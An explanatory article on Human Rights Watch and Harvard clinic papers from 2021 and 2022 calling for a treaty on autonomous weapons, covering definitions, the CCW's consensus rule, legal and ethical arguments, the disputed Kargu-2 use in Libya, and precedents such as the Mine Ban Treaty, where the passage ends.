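# Human Rights Watch's "Crunch Time on Killer Robots" (2021) and "An Agenda for Action" (2022)

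## Autonomous weapons and the treaty talks before December 2021

Once activated by a person, autonomous weapons systems use sensor data to select and attack targets, without a human choosing the specific target. Campaigners call them "killer robots". Governments have discussed them at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and much of the debate is about whether a treaty is needed to ban some of these weapons and restrict the rest.

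Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC) jointly published two papers that set out the campaigners' side. Human Rights Watch is an international non-governmental organisation that investigates abuses and lobbies governments. *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021) argued that existing law is inadequate and that states should negotiate a treaty. *An Agenda for Action* (2022) argued that they should do so outside the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the Geneva talks take place, because any single member can block a decision there.

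### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the law of armed conflict, explains how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight or electromagnetic signals. The system compares the readings with a "target profile", a stored, generalised description of a kind of target, such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and strikes if they match. Human Rights Watch and IHRC also draw the boundary here, and want a treaty to cover every system in which sensor processing, rather than a person, determines the object of attack.

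An air force that wants to destroy enemy air-defence radars could send a remotely piloted drone. The operator watches the video feed, finds a radar, judges that it is a military object and that attacking it would not cause excessive harm to nearby civilians, and fires. If a bus stops beside the radar, the operator can wait. Even if the drone steers itself along its route, it is not an autonomous weapon, because a person still picks the target.

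The same air force could instead launch a Harpy, a loitering munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). Loitering munitions are small expendable aircraft that circle over an area and dive into a target. The Harpy's target profile describes radar emissions. The crew decides when to launch it and where to send it, and it then attacks a radar that matches the profile. The manufacturer's brochure, IAI's *HARPY* (2025), calls it "fully autonomous". Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* gives its search time as 2.5 hours and its range as more than 300 miles. The HARM, a homing missile used against the same kind of target, has a search time of about four and a half minutes and a range of about 55 miles. This difference matters legally because little can change in the few minutes before a HARM arrives, whereas the Harpy's crew cannot say which radar it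 will hit or who will be next to that radar two hours after launch.

A military radar is fairly easy to describe in a profile, but other targets are harder. In *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, an ICRC explainer, Neil Davison asks how a user could know, when activating the weapon, that the shape that triggers it will be a military vehicle and not a civilian car.

The definition is wide enough to include weapons that don't use artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, along with close-in defence systems that shoot down incoming missiles. The definition excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target chosen beforehand, and software that helps a person decide what to attack. By this definition, armed forces were using autonomous weapons long before 2021, though mostly against missiles, radars and warships, in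 places without civilians, and with a supervisor who could intervene.

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic want to prohibit autonomous weapons that by their nature operate without "meaningful human control", as well as those that target people, and to regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), the press release for the first paper, explains that meaningful human control requires the technology to be understandable, predictable, and limited in where and for how long it can operate.

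Some weapons are hard to classify as either autonomous or remotely operated. Bode and Watts (2023) found that most makers of loitering munitions say a human operator authorises each strike. By that account, armies do not currently use these munitions as autonomous weapons. But Bode and Watts also describe the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts appeared to say that it had attacked autonomously in Libya a year earlier. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator performs its missions in full, but before the panel's report came out, STM had advertised it as having "both autonomous and manual modes". If an autonomous weapon differs from a remotely operated one only in its mode, outsiders cannot tell which it is by inspecting the aircraft. The public evidence on what happened in Libya remains inconclusive.

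### The Convention on Conventional Weapons

States adopted the CCW in 1980, and it entered into force in 1983. Its full short title is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It is a framework treaty: the main text holds general provisions, including the procedure for adding new agreements, while the actual bans and restrictions sit in separate protocols, each binding on the states that join it. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office, lists five:

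- Protocol I bans weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect.
- Protocol II, in its amended form, restricts mines and booby traps.
- Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons.
- Protocol IV bans blinding lasers, which states outlawed in 1995 before anyone had used them.
- Protocol V deals with unexploded and abandoned munitions left behind by war.

In July 2023 the convention had 126 parties, of which 119 had joined Protocol I and 97 had joined Protocol V. Any party may propose a new protocol on a weapon that the existing ones do not cover. For most of the past decade, supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons hoped it would be the sixth protocol.

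Several bodies would be involved. The parties meet annually, and roughly every five years they hold a Review Conference, which examines how the treaty is working and can decide to open negotiations. The first Review Conference recommended this interval, and the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) quotes the recommendation. Between these meetings, state delegations discuss autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which prepares recommendations. The GGE works under a mandate, a decision that sets out what it may do, and a mandate to discuss a subject does not permit it to negotiate a treaty.

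All of these bodies decide by consensus. "An Agenda for Action" takes its definition from a 2005 UN legal opinion, which describes consensus as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". If 124 of the convention's 125 parties in 2021 had wanted to negotiate a protocol and one had objected, there would have been no negotiation. The objector would not have needed allies or a reason. It could have blocked the protocol at any stage, because the rule applies when the GGE recommends a mandate, when the Review Conference adopts one, and when the parties adopt the finished text.

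Human Rights Watch (2021) illustrated the effect of the CCW's consensus rule with the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which states negotiated under the UN General Assembly in 2017. That conference could adopt the text by a two-thirds majority, and the treaty passed by 122 votes to one, with one abstention. Under the CCW's rule, the single vote against, cast by the Netherlands, would have defeated it.

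The example probably understates the effect of requiring consensus. The General Assembly opened those negotiations in 2016 by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. If the Assembly had needed consensus, any of the 35 could have ended the project before there was a text to vote on. But the nuclear-armed states took no part in the negotiations, and some governments defend the CCW because all the major military powers can take part in it.

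### From 2012 to autumn 2021

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic released "Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots". In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, Human Rights Watch (2024) called it the first major civil society report on the subject. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, launched publicly in 2013. By December 2021 it had more than 185 member groups in 67 countries.

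States in the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW) moved quickly at first, agreeing in 2013 to take up autonomous weapons and holding their first meeting on them in 2014. "Crunch Time on Killer Robots" dates the talks from 2013, and "An Agenda for Action" from 2014. The meetings were informal until a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over in 2017.

The GGE's main product was eleven guiding principles, adopted in 2018 and 2019. They affirm that the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". They also ask states to consider the risk that terrorists might acquire such systems. The principles impose no new obligations on states. In a 2021 review of the talks, Human Rights Watch wrote that they restate existing law and guide further discussion without offering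 a clear plan for policy. Sri Lanka's delegation had made a similar complaint, telling the GGE that the principles were neither meant nor sufficient to serve as regulation.

In 2019 the parties also gave the GGE a new mandate to develop recommendations on a "normative and operational framework" in time for the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. The wording could cover a treaty or something much weaker. Russia and Israel later maintained that it did not allow the group to recommend treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch replied, citing a dictionary, that the "development" of a framework means creating it over time, and that negotiating a treaty is one way to do that. This reading is reasonable, but it does not help much under a consensus rule if one state rejects it.

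Because of the pandemic, the GGE met partly in Geneva and partly online in September 2020, with delegates from 56 of the 125 parties taking part. At least 30 of the 46 states that spoke used the phrase "human control", but they did not necessarily agree on what to do about it. Russia did not attend, and afterwards it objected to the hybrid format and insisted that the meeting had "no official status". According to Human Rights Watch, the dispute contributed to the last-minute postponement of that November's annual meeting, and the parties settled their programme and dates for 2021 only in April of that year. The episode illustrates the daily working of the consensus rule better than the nuclear vote does, because the dispute was about procedure and still delayed the talks by several months.

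On 12 May 2021, supporters of a treaty gained an important ally when the ICRC recommended new legally binding rules. The ICRC had urged states since 2015 to set international limits, but it had not backed the campaign's central demand. In an early question-and-answer sheet, it wrote that it had "not joined these calls for now", meaning calls for a ban or a moratorium. In 2021 it asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to apply force against people. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use. It also proposed requiring human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off.

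These proposals closely resemble those of Human Rights Watch, but the ICRC has more standing with governments and armed forces than a campaigning group does. The ICRC also came to its position slowly. It was more flexible than Human Rights Watch about where the rules should be adopted. Davison writes that they could go into a new CCW protocol or another binding instrument.

When the GGE met again in September and October 2021, most of the states that spoke favoured a new treaty, while India, Russia and the United States held that existing law was enough.

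### Who wrote the papers

The 2021 paper credits only the two organisations and names no individual author. Bonnie Docherty, a senior arms researcher at Human Rights Watch who also teaches at the Harvard clinic, spoke for it in the press release. Docherty wrote the 2022 report with major contributions from seven clinic students, and Human Rights Watch (2022) calls her its lead author. Steve Goose, director of the organisation's arms division, and Mary Wareham, the division's advocacy director, edited the report.

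Human Rights Watch co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and Wareham was the campaign's founding coordinator from 2012 to 2021. Human Rights Watch and the clinic also prepared the publication that set out the campaign's proposed treaty elements. So when Human Rights Watch reports that governments' views closely match the campaign's proposals, it is comparing those views with a text it helped write. Within a week of releasing the 2022 report, Human Rights Watch presented the findings to the CCW's annual meeting, where it endorsed the campaign's call for treaty negotiations "as a co-founder" (Human Rights Watch, 2022).

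Both papers are therefore advocacy as well as legal research, but this does not make them unreliable on facts. The 2021 paper documents what governments told the GGE with links to the UN's audio recordings, which anyone can check. Its summaries need more careful reading. The introduction describes "most CCW states parties" as calling for a treaty at the autumn session, while a later passage refers only to most of the states that expressed a view. It counts at least 20 individual states plus the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 mainly developing countries that made a joint statement. Support was broad on either count, but the claim about most states parties depends on treating a bloc's statement as the position of each of its members.

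### The decision in December 2021

The GGE met once more before the Review Conference, from 2 to 8 December. Its chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen, circulated a draft report that proposed a new mandate for 2022, to "negotiate an instrument". The proposal had been removed by the last day. *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021), Stop Killer Robots' account of the session, attributes the removal to a small group that included the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia. The final report made no recommendation about future work.

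That left the matter to the Review Conference, which opened on 13 December. The states could adopt a mandate to negotiate a treaty, which Human Rights Watch urged but thought unlikely. They could also keep talking. Russia had already suggested extending the discussion mandate until the next Review Conference, in 2026, and South Korea was open to a non-binding political declaration. A negotiating mandate and further talks both required consensus. States that wanted a treaty could instead negotiate one elsewhere, either among themselves, as others had done for landmines and cluster munitions, or through the General Assembly. No single state could veto a treaty negotiated this way, though opponents could decline to join it.

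## "Crunch Time on Killer Robots" (2021): the case for new law

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic released the 23-page paper on 1 December 2021 for delegates to the GGE's last session of the year, which began the next day. They spend most of the paper arguing that existing law does not deal adequately with autonomous weapons. In the last part, they consider where to negotiate a treaty and lean towards an independent process like those for landmines and cluster munitions.

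Human Rights Watch and the clinic want a treaty with five elements:

- a scope that covers every autonomous weapon in the broad, sensor-based sense;
- a general obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force;
- a ban on developing, producing or using weapons that by their nature select and attack targets without such control;
- a ban on developing, producing or using autonomous weapons that target people;
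- positive obligations to ensure that nobody can use the remaining autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

In the press release, Human Rights Watch cites complex machine-learning systems with unpredictable or inexplicable effects as an example of weapons that inherently lack human control. The Harpy would probably fall outside both bans because it attacks radars and behaves fairly predictably, but its crew would have to limit where and for how long it searches. A drone that identified and attacked individual soldiers by itself would be illegal even if it never made a mistake.

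### Disagreement among states as an argument

The paper's count of at least 20 individual states in favour of new law is less exact than it appears. The supporting footnote gives examples rather than a full list, and names 19 states, or 20 with Venezuela, which spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement. Ireland, Luxembourg and New Zealand are included only because they signed a joint submission on ethics. The sentence the paper quotes from that submission calls for "limits on autonomy in weapons systems" but does not mention a treaty.

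On the other side, Israel, India, Russia and the United States defended existing law. The US delegation said that humanitarian law and "effective measures at the national level" could meet the challenge. China noted the disagreement without taking a side. Portugal proposed a non-binding compendium of the existing rules, which Russia, India, Australia and the United States welcomed. Austria replied that academics and civil society had already done this work, and the Philippines called the proposal a "distraction".

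Human Rights Watch and the clinic argue that states' disagreement over whether existing law is adequate is itself evidence for a treaty. They say it shows "dangerous confusion" about how the law applies, which new rules would clear up. They quote the ICRC's warning that some states may develop and use weapons that others consider unlawful.

This conflates two kinds of disagreement. States may differ over what the present rules require, for example whether a commander may launch a weapon without knowing which vehicle it will hit. Ecuador complained of this kind of legal confusion at the GGE. But states may also agree on what the rules require and differ over whether they are good enough, which is a dispute about policy. Most of the statements the paper cites are about policy. Even where the law is unclear, Portugal's compendium might have clarified it, at least for states acting in good faith.

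Another problem with the inference is that almost nothing could count against it, because by this reasoning a treaty is supported whether governments agree that the law is inadequate or disagree about it. The governments that think existing law is sufficient are also the most likely to stay outside a treaty, so their differences with its members would persist. The ICRC's warning is a better argument than disagreement alone because it identifies a practical harm. The rest of the case depends on showing particular gaps in the law, which the paper attempts to do on five grounds.

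### Humanitarian law

The law of armed conflict obliges attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians. Human Rights Watch and the clinic doubt that a fully autonomous weapon, their term for one without meaningful human control, could do so. Combatants often wear no uniform and hide among civilians. A soldier in uniform who is wounded or trying to surrender is *hors de combat* (out of the fight) and no longer a lawful target. Recognising such a soldier can depend on understanding tone of voice, facial expression, body language or local culture.

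Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of armed conflict, had answered Human Rights Watch's 2012 report in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013). He argued that the organisation had confused weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of lawful weapons. Using a weapon that cannot tell combatants from civilians would be unlawful in a town, but a commander could lawfully use it against tanks in an empty desert.

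Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, applied similar reasoning to a real weapon in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021). Commanders must already do everything feasible to verify their targets, and customary law already prohibits weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets. Nasu argues that commanders can avoid almost all of the problem by confining the drone to an area where they expect no civilians. This does not solve the problem of wounded and surrendering soldiers. Nasu concedes that image processing may fail to recognise that someone is unconscious or has internal injuries, and that using a weapon known to be incapable of sparing such people may amount to ordering that no quarter be given. Although he is sceptical of a treaty, he therefore agrees with Human Rights Watch on the part of its argument about targeting people, but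 they differ on whether the existing prohibition is enough.

The claims about what machines cannot do are empirical, and some are out of date. Human Rights Watch and the clinic contrast human understanding with machines that people must program in advance, and say that nobody could prepare a robot for an infinite number of scenarios. But developers of machine-learning systems train them on examples instead of writing out a response to each scenario, and the systems generalise to new scenarios, sometimes badly. The better objection, which the press release emphasises, is that these systems' errors are hard to predict.

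Opponents of new rules add that machines may do better than soldiers. The law review article *Autonomous Weapons* reports that states argue these weapons may be more discriminate than existing ones, reducing the risk to civilians. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, explained that proponents don't require machines to be perfect but compare them with human conduct, which is "not always a very high standard". The passage appears in Rešlová's ICRC teaching case, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Heyns added that if machines complied better than humans, there could even be an obligation to use them.

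Rosert and Sauer argue in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that campaigners take a risk by objecting to the weapons as indiscriminate, because the weapons become acceptable once people believe they can distinguish civilians from combatants. Whether they can is still disputed. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, maintains that systems deployed in recent wars cannot reliably distinguish civilians in complex urban surroundings. That is a reason to restrict those systems in cities, but it doesn't establish what later systems will be able to do.

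The second rule at issue is proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Human Rights Watch and the clinic argue that a machine that cannot tell civilians from soldiers cannot estimate either the harm or the advantage. They also argue that the comparison is qualitative, and the ICRC's commentary calls it a matter of "common sense and good faith". Finally, they point out that whether an attack is proportionate can change at the last moment, as when a bus stops beside a targeted radar.

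The last point is the hardest to answer. Nasu replies that proportionality hardly arises if commanders keep the weapon away from civilians. A commander can certainly judge proportionality before launch, but that judgement then rests on a forecast, which becomes less reliable the longer the weapon searches. This is a clearer argument for limits on time and area than for a ban. Martin (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality*, asks whether humanitarian law needs to be modified for these weapons, a question he thinks the literature has neglected.

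The paper identifies a gap in existing law, which prescribes how an attack must turn out, or what an attacker must weigh, but does not expressly require a human to decide on each target. The proposed obligation of meaningful human control would fill that gap. Diplomats have since moved towards this language. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) quotes the GGE's chair, who wrote in April 2026 that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for compliance with international law. However, a supporter of a treaty can read this wording as a new standard, while an opponent can read it as a description of what the law already requires.

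The third part of the humanitarian argument relies on the Martens Clause. Where no specific agreement applies, the clause keeps people under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch and the clinic argue that delegating force to machines breaks with custom, that robots cannot show compassion, and that surveys and public letters show widespread opposition. They conclude that a dedicated treaty should fill this gap in the law.

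The clause helps only if there is a gap in existing law, and India, Russia and the United States deny that there is one. The paper's claim about custom, that humans have "always made use-of-force decisions themselves", is also doubtful. The Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS* points out that mines operate without operator input once they are laid, and that armed forces have long applied the law to such weapons.

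Human Rights Watch and the clinic cite blinding lasers as a precedent. States disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited these weapons, but in 1995 they adopted the pre-emptive ban in Protocol IV. This is a good argument against the view that general rules make specific ones pointless, or that law must wait for victims. It is weaker evidence that states will also ban autonomous weapons. Blinding lasers are a narrow category defined by the injury they inflict, while the ICRC notes that designers could build autonomy into any weapon system. Nasu argues that weapons treaties work only when states share a political interest and a weapon's drawbacks outweigh its military benefits. Governments that expect a large advantage from autonomy have less reason to give it up.

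### Ethics and human rights

The ethical argument applies however well the weapons perform. Human Rights Watch and the clinic borrow three conditions for killing with respect for human dignity from the philosopher Peter Asaro: whoever kills must recognise the victim as a human being, understand what the loss of a life means, and reflect on whether there is enough reason to take it. A machine that matches sensor data to a profile does none of these. "Crunch Time" argues that existing law does not address the indignity of death by algorithm because the drafters of the Geneva Conventions assumed that humans would apply force. Its main remedy for this is the ban on systems that target people.

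Nasu asks why a drone that selects lawful targets accurately is less humane than long-range artillery, which kills people in groups and harms more bystanders. Gunners do not reflect on each person they kill either. This is a serious problem for Asaro's conditions, because much of modern warfare already fails to meet them. A defender could reply that someone at least decided to shell that position at that time, but would then have to accept that dignity comes in degrees.

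The dispute continued in 2025. Kevin Jon Heller had criticised the role of "the human" in arguments against autonomous weapons. Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic answered in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) that opponents need not idealise soldiers. They wrote that it matters that machines have no conception of the value of life, and that the law was designed around human capacities and limitations. Heller responded in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), doubting that the two sides would ever agree on the weapons' potential. Shany's *Programmed to Obey* (2025) opposes the weapons even if they follow the rules of hostilities better than people do, because of the importance of the human capacity to act.

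This position does not depend on how good sensors are, which is why Rosert and Sauer want campaigners to put dignity first. But anyone who holds it must be willing to forbid a weapon even if it would kill fewer civilians than the alternative. Human Rights Watch and the clinic do not address that case directly, though they acknowledge in a footnote that Asaro reasons from principles while humanitarian law focuses on outcomes.

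"Crunch Time on Killer Robots" also raises algorithmic bias. Developers train systems on flawed data, so a weapon that uses profiles of people could misidentify members of disadvantaged groups more often than others. The risk is plausible, but existing law addresses it more than the paper suggests. If a profile repeatedly mistakes civilians of one ethnicity for fighters, the weapon fails the legal requirement to distinguish civilians from combatants. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would remove the risk without anyone having to prove that failure first.

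The third ground for a new treaty is human rights law. Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, but police and border forces could use autonomous weapons at any time. Outside war, the right to life permits killing only as a last resort, when it is proportionate and necessary to protect life. Victims also have a right to a remedy. Human Rights Watch and the clinic therefore want the treaty's prohibitions to apply "under any circumstances". At least ten states stressed at the GGE that human rights law is relevant, while Israel and India opposed referring to it.

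No improvement in the technology would close this gap in humanitarian law. But human rights law already binds the police, so only a specific rule is missing. The legal scholar Benjamin Perrin makes this more modest case in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law* (2025), arguing that existing bodies of law provide the foundations and that a treaty should add the specificity and enforcement they lack.

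### Accountability and security

Suppose a commander sends out an autonomous drone to attack armoured vehicles and it destroys an ambulance. Human Rights Watch and the clinic argue that a court would struggle to convict the commander, who neither predicted nor controlled the strike. Anyone suing the programmer or manufacturer would face legal and practical obstacles, and nobody can punish the machine. They call this the accountability gap. If the treaty required meaningful human control, a person would always be responsible for the decision.

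Nasu denies that the gap exists, arguing that commanders are always accountable for the weapons they employ. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, so both can be right. Nasu describes who bears the duty, and Human Rights Watch asks whether anyone could be convicted for a particular death. Ordinary weapons also kill civilians by accident without anyone committing a crime, so an unpunished death does not by itself show a new gap. The problem becomes distinctive when users cannot predict what a weapon will do, because then they can take every required precaution and still not know what they are authorising. A ban on unpredictable systems would make deploying one the offence, and deployment is easier to prove than what a commander foresaw about a single strike.

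The last argument Human Rights Watch and the clinic make for new law is about security. They warn of an arms race and of proliferation to armed groups, because the weapons need no rare materials and are easier to mass-produce than nuclear arms. Pakistan told the GGE that states would go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers. Machines that react to one another at high speed could also escalate a conflict. Humanitarian law mostly regulates how armies use weapons, so the proposed bans also cover development and production.

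The legal point is largely correct. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, but that review does not address arms races. The political difficulty is greater here than on the other grounds. Human Rights Watch's press release lists the United States, Russia, India, China, Israel, South Korea, Turkey and Australia as investing heavily in the technology, and a treaty without most of them would not stop a race among them. Human Rights Watch and the clinic still expect a treaty to influence countries that don't join, and point out that the United States had launched only one cluster munition strike since the 2008 ban. That is weak evidence of how rivals would treat a new weapon, because it shows only one country's restraint with an ageing one.

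### Weapons in development and weapons in use

"Crunch Time on Killer Robots" does not report any battlefield use of killer robots in its main text or footnotes, nor does it mention Libya or the Kargu-2, though it is commonly summarized as warning that armies were already using such weapons in conflicts. The press release describes them as weapons "which several countries are developing". During the Review Conference that month, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch told Euronews that they were "still under development" and called for a pre-emptive ban.

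The other version probably comes from the Libyan case and the campaign's reaction to it. Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that Human Rights Watch co-founded, declared in *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* that the technology "is here now and is being used without regulation". Readers could easily attribute this claim to Human Rights Watch, the coalition's best-known member.

The coalition relied on two paragraphs in a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored violations of the arms embargo. The panel described an offensive by the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord against forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar. It wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down convoys and retreating troops. It added that these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with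 an operator.

The "or" leaves it unclear which weapon attacked whom. The sentence about programming describes what the munitions could do, but does not establish that any of them ever chose a target without an operator. The panel also did not attribute any deaths to the Kargu-2. Its phrase "significant casualties" refers to Pantsir air-defence systems, though The Verge, in an otherwise careful article that Rešlová reprints, took it to mean Haftar's troops. The date is also unclear. The offensive began in late March 2020, but the panel's table of embargo violations records the Kargu-2 as identified on 27 May, and the supporting annex is a one-page infographic about the weapon.

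Journalists mostly kept the caveats but put them after the news. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) first reported that a drone that can select its own targets had attacked soldiers, then added "if confirmed". The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) was more cautious. A public radio story carried by WRVO (2021) announced the weapon's "wartime debut", then noted that the panel had not explicitly said it killed anyone.

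Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst whose article helped to spread the story, said in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), "We don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people". According to anonymous sources in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021), the drones flew to the area by themselves, but operators then decided on the strikes. This account fits the manufacturer's denial.

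More evidence might not settle the matter, because the answer depends on how autonomous weapons are defined. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls it "impossible to say" whether Libya crossed a threshold. Most definitions would include the drones if they recognised and chose among many kinds of target, but if they only locked on to and tracked something through a camera, they resembled older homing weapons.

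However, the paper's own scope is broad enough to include older missile defences and radar-hunting munitions, so by that standard the threshold had already been crossed before 2020. The panel's table also lists a Harpy, identified in Libya in April 2020, seven weeks before the Kargu-2.

Human Rights Watch and the clinic sometimes conflate the broad category of autonomous weapons with the narrower one of weapons without meaningful human control. They write that autonomous weapons were "not yet a technological possibility" when states drafted the Geneva Conventions and their protocols. That is defensible for the narrow category, but false for the broad one if it includes mines, as the ICRC's definition does. Their case for urgency concerns the narrow category and weapons that target people, and describing those weapons as "in development" was reasonable on the public evidence of 2021.

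The Kargu-2 shows why Human Rights Watch wants to ban the development and production of such weapons as well as their use. STM had advertised an autonomous mode for the drone, which Nasu describes as designed to attack people. Under the proposed treaty, building that mode would be a violation whether or not anyone had used it in Libya. Inspectors would still have to prove that the mode existed, and UNIDIR warns that even taking such a weapon apart will not always reveal what it can do.

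## "An Agenda for Action" (2022): the case for leaving the CCW

The Sixth Review Conference ended on 17 December 2021 without a mandate to negotiate. States agreed only that the GGE should "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" on autonomous weapons, and gave it ten days of meetings in 2022. Vincent Boulanin's chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, describes the text, which delegates had negotiated informally in private, as mostly a renewal of the old mandate. A US proposal to spend two years on a code of conduct won little support, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). On the last day, sixteen states, including Switzerland, Germany and Brazil, issued a joint statement asking governments to invoke consensus "responsibly and seldom" to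 protect their positions.

The GGE next met on 7 March 2022, eleven days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia complained that sanctions discriminated against its delegation, because some of its experts could not fly directly from Moscow to Geneva, and refused to let the meeting adopt an agenda. Two days into the five-day meeting, the chair, Brazil's ambassador Flávio Damico, switched to informal sessions, which the normal rules of procedure do not govern. Delegates could then discuss one another's proposals, but campaigners had limited access, as Ray Acheson reported in *We will not weaponise our way out of horror* (2022) for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom.

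In July the group met formally again. In the draft report, Damico tried to record where states agreed on limits for the weapons and on human involvement in their use. Boulanin writes that Russia, Cuba and, to some extent, India criticised most of the draft and spent much of their speaking time on formalities. The final version, the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), recommended that the group "intensify" its consideration of proposals. It kept a paragraph affirming existing law that states are responsible for wrongful acts involving these weapons.

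"Crunch Time on Killer Robots" (2021), by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, treated leaving the CCW as a fallback if the Review Conference failed. Their 40-page "An Agenda for Action", released on 10 November 2022, six days before the CCW's annual meeting, made leaving the main recommendation. The change was partly one of emphasis, since they had already written in 2021 that it was time to act elsewhere "barring unexpected progress". The new report added an explanation of why the Geneva talks had stalled and a model for replacing them.

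### Four faults and four remedies

Human Rights Watch and the clinic fault the CCW because its members lack a common purpose, decide by consensus, set no deadlines, and in some cases try to exclude campaigners. They want a process in which states commit to creating new law at the outset, decide by majority vote, set an ambitious deadline, and admit a wide range of governments, UN agencies and non-governmental organisations.

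"An Agenda for Action" draws its evidence for the lack of common purpose mainly from the July session. Most states favoured binding rules that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. A few military powers wanted only voluntary measures, and Russia opposed any new rules. Russia also praised the weapons because, unlike soldiers, they do not panic. Panama replied that the forum was not meant for promoting arms.

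Boulanin is more positive about the same session. He found that the gap between governments had narrowed and that many now accepted organising the discussion around a combination of prohibitions and regulations. Even the states behind the US-led proposal acknowledged that their proposal might be compatible with this approach. Governments still disagreed about whether the result should be a treaty, and the head of the US delegation repeatedly said that "form should follow function". They therefore agreed more on content than the word "gridlock" suggests, but the remaining dispute over binding law was the one Human Rights Watch cared about most.

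Cuba's role complicates the diagnosis. Human Rights Watch lists it among 40 countries calling for new international law, yet Boulanin names it with Russia and India among the main opponents of the GGE's draft texts in both 2021 and 2022, so a government can share the campaign's stated goal and still obstruct a particular meeting. Requiring participants to commit to a treaty would not have kept Cuba out, but majority voting would have let the other states proceed.

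Consensus is therefore the most important of the four faults. Human Rights Watch and the clinic add that the veto favours major powers in practice, because a small state that blocks a decision risks alienating important allies, while a major power can usually block one without serious consequences. The rule also makes responsibility hard to assign. After the Review Conference, Human Rights Watch chiefly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel. The 2022 report gives Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as examples. Since one objection is enough to block a decision, nobody could tell which of these governments would have objected on its own.

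The complaint about deadlines is weaker, because a deadline puts little pressure on a government that is content with no result. Germany proposed that the GGE meet for 20 days in 2023. The United States, the United Kingdom and others supported this, but Russia and a few others objected, and the July session left the number undecided. More meeting time might have helped, but the GGE had already missed one deadline, the Sixth Review Conference.

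On inclusion, Human Rights Watch and the clinic report that Russia and India interrupted a non-governmental organisation in July while it was commenting on the draft report. Many delegations, including the US, defended the organisation, and the chair let it continue. But days after the release of "An Agenda for Action", the CCW's annual meeting adopted the GGE's report only after campaigners had been made to leave, according to Stop Killer Robots' *States adopt vacuous CCW report on killer robots* (2022).

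### Three treaties negotiated elsewhere

Human Rights Watch and the clinic draw their model from the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. All three came after states failed to agree by consensus.

At the CCW's First Review Conference, states tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban the weapons. ("An Agenda for Action" dates the conference to 1994 and 1995, but it ran from 1995 to 1996.) In October 1996, 75 states that wanted a ban met in Ottawa, where Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return and sign a treaty by the end of 1997. They discussed drafts in Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels, then negotiated the final text in Oslo from 1 to 18 September 1997. The Oslo rules allowed them to decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, but they never needed to vote. In December, 121 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty.

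The organisers controlled who could take part. Only governments that had endorsed a draft declaration calling for urgent negotiations could participate in the first Ottawa meeting. States could negotiate in Oslo only if they had signed another declaration, which committed them to conclude a treaty by the end of the year. Others could attend as observers, so opponents could listen and lobby but could not vote or block decisions.

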